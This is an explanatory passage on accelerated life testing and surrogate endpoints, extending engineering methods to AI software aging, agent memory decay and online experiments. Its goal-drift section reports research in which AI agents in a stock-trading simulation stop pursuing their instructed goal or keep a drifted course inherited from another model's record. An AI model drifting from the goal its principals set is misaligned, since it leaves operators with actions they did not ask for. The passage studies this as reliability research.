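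Suppose an electronic part runs at 55°C in normal use and at 125°C in the test, and that it fails through a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvins, and the difference between their reciprocals is about 0.000536. Multiplying this by *E*/*k*, which is about 8,123, gives 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. A test of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, therefore represents about 78,000 hours of normal use, or roughly nine years.

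To estimate the activation energy, engineers test groups of parts at several temperatures. If the Arrhenius relationship holds, a plot of the logarithm of lifetime against 1/*T* is a straight line, and its slope gives *E*. Escobar and Meeker show such a plot for an electronic device that normally runs at 10°C. None of 30 devices failed at that temperature, while 10 of 100 failed at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C and 14 of 15 at 80°C. The failures in the three hotter groups determine the line, which engineers extend to 10°C. They also need a model of how lifetimes vary between devices, such as the Weibull distribution.

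Because *E* is in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect on the factor. For the electronic part, an activation energy of 0.6 eV would reduce the factor from 78 to 42, and 0.8 eV would raise it to 145. The same 1,000 hours could represent from under 5 years to more than 16.

Errors this large are realistic. Jacobson and Celina (2026), in *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations*, reviewed tests of the plastics and rubbers in nuclear power plants. Among 22 results for one family of cable rubbers, all based on how far the material could stretch before breaking, the activation energy ranged from 0.65 to 1.35 eV. They calculate that a material that survives 28 days at 140°C should last 50 years at 50°C if its activation energy is 0.83 eV, or 1,280 years if it is 1.24 eV.

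When engineers at Swedish plants don't know the activation energy, they assume 0.8 eV, which is meant to be cautious. About 13% of the published values that Jacobson and Celina analyzed were lower, but the share was 37% among values measured below 100°C. Activation energies therefore seem to be lower near normal operating temperatures. If so, engineers who measure them in hotter tests will predict lifetimes that are too long.

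### A fault that heat speeds up less

A product can fail in several ways, and each has its own acceleration factor. Suppose the electronic part has a second fault, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. Its acceleration factor between 55°C and 125°C is about 6.5, so the 1,000-hour test represents nine years of use at 55°C for the first fault but only nine months for the second.

If the second fault destroys the part after three years of normal use, the part will pass the test and then fail in the field. Running the test until something breaks may not help. The table assumes that the first fault alone would take 20 years to destroy the part:

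| | First fault (0.7 eV) | Second fault (0.3 eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to failure in normal use at 55°C | 20 years | 3 years |
| Time to failure in a test at 125°C | 2,260 hours | 4,070 hours |
| Time to failure in a test at 85°C | 22,000 hours | 10,800 hours |

At 125°C, every part would fail from the first fault before the second appeared. Engineers would find the cause, apply the correct factor for it, and predict a life of 20 years, but customers' parts would fail after three years. Testing at 85°C would reveal the second fault first but would take about 15 months.

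Cable insulation becomes brittle as it reacts with oxygen from the air. The oxygen must seep in from the surface, and heat usually speeds up the reaction more than the seepage. In a hot test, the outer layer can use up the oxygen before it reaches the interior, so the insulation usually ages less evenly than it would in normal use. Jacobson and Celina recommend checking test samples for differences between the surface and the interior.

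### Conditions for a valid prediction

An accelerated test gives a valid prediction of lifetime only if four conditions hold:

- The stress speeds up the same process that causes failure in normal use.
- Engineers know the law that links the amount of stress to the speed of that process.
- Damage adds up in a known way.
- Data from products in normal use have confirmed the prediction.

In the LED test, engineers used six temperatures and two levels of electric current. Under the harshest combination, 130°C and 40 milliamperes, the LEDs began to fail through a different process. The engineers at first included those results, and got physically impossible estimates of how long the LEDs would last in normal use. Escobar and Meeker left the results from that combination out of their own analysis. The error was easy to notice because the estimates were impossible, but the engineers might have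 believed a plausible wrong estimate, such as 20 years instead of 10.

More stress can even slow the damage. *Investigation of Inverse Temperature Effects During Thermal-Radiation Aging of Semicrystalline Cable Insulation*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes materials that lose durability faster at low temperatures than at high ones for the same dose of radiation. PNNL found no such effect in another experiment, on cable insulation at 60°C to 115°C, so engineers cannot assume that one cable will behave like another.

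Even when the process stays the same, the law that describes it may hold only over a limited range, so engineers disagree about how large an acceleration factor they can trust. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who considered factors of 10 reasonable but wrote that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". Swedish nuclear plants allow factors of up to 250 unless a supplier can justify more. Jacobson and Celina recommend no more than 100, which means at least six months of testing for a 50-year life. The factor of 78 in the example above is within Jacobson and Celina's limit but well above the 10 that Evans considered reasonable.

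A longer test at a milder temperature requires less extrapolation. Jacobson and Celina cite a cable insulation that had still not reached the end of its useful life after 11 years at 99°C. Assuming an activation energy of 0.79 eV, researchers predicted that it would last 470 years at 50°C. They found that the activation energy would have to average about 0.34 eV for the insulation to last less than 60 years, and they considered that value exceedingly low. The conclusion that the insulation will last at least 60 years is therefore much safer than the 470-year prediction, which may be far off.

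Engineers also need to know how damage adds up when conditions vary. For metal parts, they often assume that each load uses up a fixed fraction of the part's life, which is known as Miner's rule. If a part can survive 10,000 small loads or 1,000 large ones, then 5,000 small loads and 500 large ones, in any order, should use up its life.

Other kinds of damage don't add up so simply. According to *Sequential versus Simultaneous Aging of XLPE Nuclear Cable Insulation* (2020), the combined effect of heat and radiation on cable insulation is not the sum of their separate effects. A test that applies one after the other may therefore give a different result from years of exposure to both at once. PNNL (2023) also describes a concern that earlier tests, which delivered a lifetime's radiation quickly, may have underestimated the damage from the same dose delivered slowly.

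Data from normal use can reveal errors that an accelerated test cannot. Dafinca, Weidberg and colleagues (2013) had exact failure times for lasers in the ATLAS detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The detector had about 6,000 laser channels, and lasers of this type can fail early in humid air. They also ran accelerated tests on the same kind of laser, which let them build a more accurate model of how conditions affect its lifetime. For a new product meant to last decades, such data do not yet exist, so engineers must rely on records from similar older products and keep checking the new one in use.

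## Which accelerated tests carry over to AI systems

Heat and voltage cannot speed up the failures of an AI model, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, do not wear out with use. In 2021, Hong and colleagues proposed three other ways to accelerate a test: using the system more often, giving it harder inputs, or running it in conditions that its training did not cover. For example, a self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day should fail sooner than one that covers 20, and photographs of identical twins are hard inputs for facial recognition software. Hong and colleagues considered calculating the acceleration factor the key step, but they left open how to do it.

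### More use, harder inputs and harsher conditions

Heavier use shortens a test only if failures depend on how often people use a system rather than how much time passes. Many software faults depend on use in this way. But if a model has no memory, asking it more questions only helps testers find rare failures. To study accumulating harm, testers have to link the uses so that each one starts from what the last one left, such as an edited program or a file of notes.

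Testing with harder inputs can have an acceleration factor if their frequency in normal use is known. Suppose that one in every 10,000 attempts to open a face-recognition lock comes from the owner's identical twin. If testers use only twins, each attempt counts as 10,000 normal attempts for measuring how often the lock mistakes a twin for the owner, though it reveals little about how the lock works in poor light. For other hard inputs, the frequency is unknown. Attackers, for instance, can alter an image slightly so that a model misreads it, but nobody knows how often a given system will receive such an image. Testing with altered images can find weak points, as a highly accelerated limit test does for machines, but it cannot predict how often the system will fail.

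*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends the proposal to AI agents. Its harsher conditions include web pages with hidden traps, corrupted memories and tools that crash. These tests also look for weak points, by checking how an agent's performance degrades and whether the agent and its safeguards detect, contain and recover from the fault. The paper describes a laboratory test in which researchers attacked an image classifier with different amounts of noise while retraining it, and its accuracy fell and recovered. The test measured how well the classifier resisted noise, but the amount of noise can't be converted into a length of normal use.

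Results from accelerated tests of machines also need to be confirmed in products in normal use. Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems with suitable public records, because companies that test them in California must report their mileage and each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 such events from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Cruise's rate per mile fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. No public record yet links agents' failures to hours worked or actions taken over a long period. Pan and colleagues conclude that mechanisms found in simulated agent tests must be confirmed in the field before they can be used to estimate failure rates. They add that evidence may stop applying when a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Developers may replace a model within months, far sooner than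 a cable, which stays the same product for decades.

### Programs that deteriorate while they run

A running program can deteriorate even if nobody changes its code. It may fail to release memory, leave files locked, or accumulate small rounding errors until it slows down or crashes. Engineers have studied this *software aging* since the 1990s. Unlike technical debt, it usually clears when the program is restarted. Hong and colleagues doubted that testers could accelerate aging in software because they thought software usually does not age, but their reasoning leaves out this kind of deterioration.

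*A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (Cotroneo, Iannillo and colleagues, 2020) tested phones from four manufacturers under heavy workloads for hours at a time. The phones became less responsive in every configuration, and the trend did not improve between Android versions 5 and 7. Much of the problem came from lists of data that kept growing inside a central system process. Clearing selected lists reduced the aging, which supports this explanation. The study also cites an earlier investigation of a network of Unix computers, in which aging caused about a third of failures. Heavy workloads therefore bring on a kind of failure that also occurs in ordinary use.

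In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025), Santos, Andrade and Natella applied this method to programs written by a language model. They had a coding service called Bolt write four web applications: an image converter, a credit card password manager, a process monitor, and a tool that checks whether a website is online. All four passed their functional tests. The researchers then sent each one a constant stream of requests for 50 hours.

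They looked for trends with the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of measurements and counts how often the later one is higher. For example, if five hourly readings of memory use are 2.0, 2.1, 2.05, 2.2 and 2.3 gigabytes, the later reading is higher in nine of the ten pairs. Five readings in random order would rise at least this consistently only about 4% of the time. A related method, Sen's slope, estimates how fast the measurements are changing by taking the median of the slopes between all the pairs, which here is about 0.07 gigabytes an hour.

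A test that measured only speed would have missed most of the aging in the four applications. Memory use rose significantly in all of them. The password manager gained about 1.5 gigabytes over the test, while the process monitor's memory grew about one eighteenth as fast. Response times rose in two applications and fell in the other two. The image converter slowed by about 0.8 milliseconds an hour according to the study's tables (the text gives 770, apparently by mistake). Over 50 hours, that is about 1.5% of its average response time.

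At the rate memory use grew with the password manager under the test's heavy load, the server's 16 gigabytes would fill up in another two to three weeks. If the program leaks a little memory with each request, filling the server at a tenth of the load would take about half a year. If the leak comes from a task that runs every minute, the load would make no difference. Santos and colleagues did not repeat the test at a lower load, so their result doesn't provide an acceleration factor. They also didn't test human-written programs for comparison, and they measured the memory of the whole server, which other software may have affected. Cotroneo and colleagues guarded against false trends by requiring at least two other statistical tests to agree with the Mann–Kendall test.

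### Agents whose memory gets worse

An agent with a memory resembles a running program. Its weights stay fixed, but its stored notes change after every conversation. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure how such agents deteriorate. They describe each update of the memory as

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where $M_t$ is the memory before session *t*, $H_t$ is the conversation in that session, and *U* is the procedure that writes the new memory. Its settings θ include the model that does the writing. Harm can accumulate because each memory is made from the one before. If an update drops a fact, later updates cannot restore it unless it comes up again in conversation.

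The researchers generated long series of conversations in six settings, including research, household planning and software development. In one series, the user mentions a library membership number early on. An uncle's number, a cousin's number and others come up in later sessions. At ten checkpoints, the agent has to give the user's own number from memory, and a program compares its answer with the correct one.

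The main experiments used 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with ten memory systems and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some further experiments used 200 sessions. Running eighteen simulated histories of 50 sessions cost only about $1 to $18 for each combination of model and memory system, not counting some reused results.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of aging:

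- *Compression aging* occurs when the agent drops facts while writing or rewriting its memory. They measured it as the share of early facts missing at session 50.
- *Interference aging* occurs when similar facts crowd out one that is still in memory. The measure is the fall in accuracy on stored facts between sessions 8 and 50.
- *Revision aging* occurs when a fact has changed and the agent gives a different version from the current one. The measure is how often this happens.
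- *Maintenance aging* follows a change to the system itself, such as a new model. The measure is the extra loss of stored facts compared with an identical run without the change.

The table gives the losses for four memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in percentage points:

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches complete transcripts | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
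| Rewrites one summary after every session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Keeps the latest session and a summary of older ones | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| Edits a notebook after every session | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often retrieve the wrong one, while systems that rewrite a short summary lose facts that never changed. The notebook did well with this model but poorly with the older GPT-4o mini, which lost 76% of the facts. The maintenance figures are less certain. For example, the 24-point loss had a standard deviation of 50 points across 18 histories, so its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 47 points.

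Better models prevented some kinds of aging but not others. When GPT-4o mini was given the complete history, its factual accuracy fell from 93% at session 8 to 8% at session 50, while Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed at 97%. With the transcript search, accuracy fell by 29 to 52 points for all five models compared, because even a better model cannot use a passage that the search does not return.

A newer model can make memory loss worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a summary-based memory from Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the agent lost an additional 64% of the facts it had stored. Haiku 5.5 also lost more facts than Haiku 4.5 when each used that memory system from the start.

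### Locating the fault

A wrong answer does not reveal whether the agent failed to store a fact, failed to find it, or misread it. To distinguish these causes, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent works normally.
2. A perfect search gives the agent every relevant item in its own memory.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages from the original conversations.

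In the last two conditions, the agent also receives the competing facts, so it still has to work out which fact answers the question. If accuracy were 60%, 85% and 98% in the three conditions, the agent would lose 25 points through poor searching, 13 through poor storage and 2 through poor use of the evidence.

In one test, the user had a budgeting app that worked with ZephyrBank, while an acquaintance's app worked with StarlingBank. Six of seven memory systems answered with the acquaintance's bank. A perfect search corrected three of them. The other three needed the original conversations, because they had dropped ZephyrBank or lost its link to the user's app. The answers alone would not show that the six systems needed different repairs.

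The researchers also varied how many times a fact changed during a 200-session history. GPT-6 Luna then had to give the current value and say how many values there had been:

| Number of versions | Current value, transcript search | Current value, full history | Count, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 97% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 94% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 83% | 6% |

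Transcript search worked almost perfectly with up to ten versions, but failed quickly beyond that because a single search no longer returned every version. A tester who tried only six and ten versions would have seen almost no decline. The counting errors grew more steadily, even though the model had the whole history in its context.

Another case shows the advantage of measuring the memory itself. A user mentioned a favorite cosmetics brand in session 4, and the agent named it correctly at every checkpoint through session 30. During that time, the summary that served as the agent's memory grew, and the line about the brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through it. In each of the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its word limit and the system cut text from the end, so the brand was lost. A 30-session test of the agent's answers would have found no problem, but a tester who tracked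 the line's position could have predicted the loss.

### Whether simulated sessions predict real ones

At one session per working day, 200 real sessions would take about nine months. An agent's memory does not fade overnight, so running the sessions back to back should make little difference if their content is the same. This makes harms from agent memory better suited to accelerated testing than most of the harms discussed so far.

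The 50-session version goes further by packing in the competing facts of a 200-session history. But it does not speed up every kind of aging equally. If each kind depends only on the number of events that drive it, the acceleration factors would be:

| Kind of aging | Events that drive it | In 50 sessions | In 200 sessions | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Competing values for each fact | 12 | 12 | 4 |
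| Revision | Versions of each changing fact | 24 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Compression | Updates of the memory | 50 | 200 | 1 |

If each update had a 1% chance of losing a given fact, an agent would lose about 39% of its facts in 50 updates and 87% in 200. Someone who treated a 50-update test as equivalent to 200 sessions would therefore greatly underestimate compression aging. Maintenance aging has no fixed acceleration factor, since it depends on when developers replace a model. Machines with two faults that respond differently to heat present the same difficulty.

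A 50-session test also ends before the summaries reach their maximum length. The two summary-based systems can use up to 2% of the words in the history, but never more than 4,000. At about 1,800 words a session, they reach that maximum after roughly 110 sessions. From then on, the history keeps growing but the summary cannot, so facts may disappear faster.

Zhu and colleagues have not reported how well results from the 50-session version match those from the 200-session one. That comparison would take few resources, but it would only check one simulation against another. The simulated user states most test facts within the first eight sessions and seldom returns to them, whereas real users repeat facts that matter to them and correct the agent's mistakes, both of which could slow the aging.

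Other features of the benchmark make it too easy. Most questions name exactly what the agent should recall, such as the user's nutritionist. When the researchers asked for an email to the nutritionist without asking who that was, accuracy fell from the earliest sessions. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of replies asked the user for the missing information. The benchmark could therefore overstate or understate how quickly a deployed agent would deteriorate. Zhu and colleagues leave the comparison with real deployments to future work.

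No AI test appears to have an acceleration factor that researchers have confirmed with field data. For agent memory, they could get one by asking agents in normal use the same kind of questions as in the simulation after 50, 100 and 200 real sessions, then comparing the losses in the two settings.

### Agents that lose sight of their goal

During a long task, an agent may also stop pursuing the goal it was given, which researchers call *goal drift*. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied it with a stock-trading simulation that Arike and colleagues had introduced in 2025. The agent's instructions were to maximize profit, while messages during the simulation urged it to favor companies with low emissions. The drift score was

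$$\text{Drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in line with the goal} - \text{money against it}}{\text{total budget}}$$

An agent with 70% of its budget in profitable stocks and 30% in low-emission ones would score 0.3. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, but the seven newer models and variants, all from 2025, showed almost no drift.

The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had them continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

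More inherited history made recovery harder. In a variation, GPT-4o mini had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then maximize profit for ten steps before another model took over. After the shorter history, two models consistently returned to the profit goal within ten steps, but after the longer one only GPT-5.1 did. Many of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Unclear instructions may explain part of this behavior, since GPT-5 mini recovered fully in the earlier test only when told explicitly that the goal covered stocks it already held. Inherited history had a different effect in a simulated emergency room, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

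Starting an agent from another agent's drifted record is like testing a machine with a part that is already worn. This test shows within a few steps how the agent behaves once drift is present, which matters when a company switches models mid-task. It does not show how long the agent would take to drift by itself. The newer models hardly drifted in the normal 30-step test, so there is no baseline drift rate for calculating an acceleration factor.

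The software around a model can also affect drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a game-playing agent in which separate code stored and enforced the plan. With that code switched off, the agent abandoned the plan at every step the test could score. The result comes from a few runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level, so it is weak evidence about useful agents. Still, it suggests that testers should study the whole system, because testing the model alone could give a different rate of drift.

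Some published figures on drift come from simulations rather than tests of working agents. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) projects from 847 simulated workflows that task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifted ones. Part of the contrast is circular, because Rath classified systems as drifted using an index that includes how often people had to intervene, then reported that drifted systems needed about three times as many interventions. The figures illustrate how much damage drift could do under the simulation's assumptions, but they are not evidence of how often it occurs.

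### Which harms testers can speed up

Compressing the history is a plausible way to test agent memory, provided that testers calculate a separate acceleration factor for each kind of aging and keep the software and its limits the same as in normal use.

Code also suits accelerated testing in one respect, because an agent can make a year's worth of weekly changes in a few days. SlopCodeBench already does this on a small scale, with up to eight rounds of extension. But how much trouble a poor design causes depends on which changes people later want, as it did with the agent's narrow repair in the scheduling library. Testers can invent many sequences of requests and report the range of results, but they have to guess which requests are realistic. They could also take a project as it stood several years ago and replay the changes its users actually wanted, although the model may have seen the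 finished code during training.

Human skills are much harder to test in this way, because people forget over calendar time and miss out on practice. A hospital could schedule a year's worth of AI-assisted colonoscopies in two months, but the doctors would have only two months to forget, and they might perform worse just because they were tired. Researchers could instead vary how much unassisted work people do, for example by assigning some to use AI for half of their cases and others for all of them. If skills fade through lack of practice, the second group should lose them faster, but researchers would need long-term results to learn how much faster.

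Simulated users do not solve this problem, because a language model playing a doctor does not lose diagnostic skill by using an AI tool. The researcher has to specify how quickly the simulated doctor's skill fades, and the results follow from that assumption. Simulations can help researchers plan a study, for example by helping them decide how many doctors to recruit, but they cannot replace measuring real people.

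Researchers have more reason to trust a simulation when real tests confirm its predictions. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Fremont and colleagues (2020) that repeated simulated self-driving tests on a real track. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The simulation therefore raised many false alarms and missed some dangers, even though engineers understand the physics of cars well. For simulated users, a comparable check would be to predict the results of a months-long trial measuring skill or loneliness before anyone had seen those results. Matching a single conversation would not be enough, because the simulation also has to reproduce how people change.

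Researchers can model social feedback but cannot speed it up in the real world. In the crime-prediction example, a computer could simulate twenty years of patrols, arrests and retraining in an afternoon. This would show whether a small difference between neighborhoods grows or fades under given assumptions. But real police, residents and courts would respond to the patrols over years, and the simulation can include only the responses its designers thought of. A police department could retrain the real system every month instead of every year, but each round would then include only about a twelfth as many new arrests. Random variation would have a larger effect, so monthly retraining might behave differently from the yearly retraining it was meant to represent.

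## Predicting long-run effects from short-run measures

When testers cannot speed up a slow harm, they can measure something early, called a surrogate, and use it to predict what will happen later. Cancer researchers, for example, can measure tumor size instead of waiting to count deaths. This saves years when the surrogate is good, but a bad one can predict the opposite of what later happens.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared them with a placebo in 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of 10 months, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with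 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs had improved the surrogate, extra beats, but the death rate was more than twice as high. Heart-rhythm disturbances (arrhythmias), which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two thirds of the deaths.

Extra heartbeats predicted death in patients who took no drug. But the drugs must also have affected survival in some way that a count of extra beats did not measure.

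### Prentice's condition

In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for calling a measure a surrogate. As Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, puts it, the rate of the true outcome at any time must be independent of the treatment, given the history of the surrogate up to that time. In symbols,

$$\lambda(t \mid S(t), x) = \lambda(t \mid S(t))$$

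where λ is the hazard rate of the true outcome at time *t*, *S*(*t*) is the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* is the treatment. Once we know how the surrogate has behaved, learning which treatment someone received should not change our estimate of their risk. Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the outcome, since otherwise a change in it would tell us nothing about anyone's risk.

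If the condition had held in CAST, patients with equally few extra beats would have had the same death rate on the drugs as on the placebo. Because the drugs reduced extra beats, and fewer extra beats were associated with a lower risk of death, the treated group would have had fewer deaths than the placebo group.

A measure can meet the condition for one treatment but not for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which work differently. Similarly, a measure that predicts the long-run effect of making a chatbot faster might not predict the long-run effect of changing its personality.

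People can also generalize too far from evidence that a surrogate failed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the CAST drugs, argues that doctors went beyond the evidence when they applied CAST's result to other kinds of heart disease. The trial had enrolled only people who had suffered a heart attack within the previous two years.

### The surrogate index

One measure rarely captures everything that a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-run measures into a single prediction of the long-run outcome. Their method uses two sets of data. An experiment records who received the treatment and how they did in the short run. A set of past records contains the same short-run measures and the long-run outcome, but not the treatment. The method has three steps:

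1. In the past records, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome *Y* from the short-run measures *S* and background characteristics *X*, such as age.
2. Use the model to predict the long-run outcome of each person in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction for treated people with the average for untreated people.

The model's prediction is the surrogate index:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x]$$

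If the treatment was assigned at random, the forecast of its effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{\text{treated}} - \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{\text{untreated}}$$

where the bars denote averages. When the model is linear, this amounts to multiplying the effect on each short-run measure by that measure's weight and adding up the results. Suppose that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2. If past records give each mathematics point a weight of 0.5 percentage points of high school graduation, and each reading point a weight of 1, the forecast is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 percentage points.

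Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and tried to predict them using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and public aid, they came close to the program's measured effect on employment over nine years. The forecast was also more precise than the direct measurement, with a standard error 35% smaller. However, the researchers could tell how many quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year results, which someone evaluating a new program would not have. All four sites were also running the same program in the same state.

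The forecast is correct only under three assumptions:

- **No confounding.** No unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, or both the short-run measures and the outcome.
- **Full mediation.** The treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measures.
- **Stability.** The short-run measures predict the outcome in the same way in the past records and in the experiment.

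Random assignment removes confounding of the treatment but not of the short-run measures. As Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain, Prentice's condition requires both full mediation and the absence of hidden confounding between short-run and long-run outcomes. In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), which develops a variant for data with hidden confounding, Prentice's condition and stability are

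$$A \perp Y \mid S, X \qquad \text{and} \qquad G \perp Y \mid S, X$$

where *A* is the treatment, *G* shows which data set a person belongs to, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Athey and colleagues point out that the two data sets cannot reveal whether Prentice's condition holds, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome. Researchers have to defend it with other evidence, such as earlier experiments that ran long enough to check the forecast.

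### A forecast with the wrong sign

Suppose a company tests an AI assistant and wants to know how it will affect users' own skill a year later. The assistant raises first-week satisfaction by 5 points. In past data, each extra point of satisfaction adds 0.4 points to skill after a year, so the company forecasts a gain of 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. But the assistant also does work that users would otherwise have practiced, and the lost practice lowers their skill by 3 points. The forecast misses this loss because the company did not measure practice, and the true effect is 2 − 3 = −1 point.

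This is a *sign reversal*, in which the short-run effect is good and the long-run effect is bad, or the other way round. Testing more users would not correct it. With enough users, the company might report a gain of 2 points with a margin of error of 0.1, but that margin would cover random variation and not the missing 3 points.

The forecast improves if the company also measures early practice, which it had left out. If the assistant cuts early practice by 6 hours, and past data show that each hour adds half a point to skill, the index subtracts 3 points and gives the correct answer of −1. This works only if the past data include hours of practice.

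The other assumptions can fail in the same example. Motivated people may be more satisfied and quicker to learn. If half of the 0.4 reflects their motivation, raising satisfaction adds only 1 point of skill, and the true effect is −2. The users in the past data might also have been satisfied because they had been taught well, whereas the assistant satisfies people by doing their work. Raising satisfaction might then add nothing to skill, and the true effect would be −3.

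A surrogate can give the wrong sign for a long-run effect even if the whole effect passes through the surrogate. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, describe how it could happen on a streaming service. For example, a service might have 800 loyal subscribers, who will stay whatever happens, and 200 who are thinking of leaving. A change adds two hours of weekly viewing for each loyal subscriber and removes one hour for each of the others. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours, but if losing an hour makes the wavering subscribers 5 percentage points more likely to cancel, the company loses 10 more of them.

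### What online platforms have found

Online platforms face this problem constantly. The large ones run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most lasting two weeks or less, but they care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop on the subject, attended by 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run effects. They also thought that published research overstates how common these reversals are, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper.

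Some public evidence supports using short-run measures to predict long-run effects. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

The most detailed check comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 test groups from 200 experiments on the company's recommendation software. They used 14 days of data to predict each user's average over 63 days. The forecast and the full 63 days of data led to the same conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95% of the time.

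That figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant difference" would have been right that often. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average they were used to predict. The reported figures do not quite fit together either. If 86.5% of the forecasts and 79% of the two-month results were not significant, as the study reports, the conclusions must have differed in at least 7.5% of cases.

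The results for changes worth launching are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the forecast, 79% also showed a significant benefit at two months. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes that showed a significant benefit at two months, and none that turned out to be significantly worse.

Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the improvements is acceptable, since the company could make up for it by running about 53% more two-week tests. The argument is sensible when the aim is to find improvements, but it would not apply to a forecast that missed a third of harmful changes, because more tests would not help people whom an earlier launch had already harmed.

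The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. Workshop participants said that when a social media platform changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half of its long-run size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test would show only 15% of the long-run effect and a two-week test 28%. A change that eventually drove away 1% of daily users would look like a loss of 0.15% after a week, which a team could easily dismiss as noise.

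### Learning from earlier experiments

Many participants distrusted indexes based on records of what users did without an experiment. People with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so the records exaggerate how much increasing use this week would increase use next year. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, forecasts from such records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

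A platform can instead check whether the changes that raised a short-run measure in past experiments also raised the long-run outcome. This introduces a subtler error. Suppose a change does nothing, but the treated group happens to contain more enthusiastic users. That group will be more active both in the first week and six months later, so the early measure will seem to predict the later one. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users into two random halves, then measuring the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

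Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence that the data violated both Prentice's condition and stability. Their own method predicts an experiment's effect on day 55 from past experiments whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days. It needs a large collection of long experiments, which few organizations have.

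Participants also warned against applying an index to a different kind of change from the one it was learned from. An index learned from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on ranking, much as Prentice's blood-pressure measure would be for cholesterol drugs.

### When short-run results misled platforms

Sigerson and colleagues also collected exceptions, most of which involve the quality or relevance of what users see:

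| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group | After one month, views of content were up by about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
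| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users gradually lost confidence and came back less often |
| Pandora varied the amount of advertising | Effects were visible at two months | After a year, effects could be more than twice as large |

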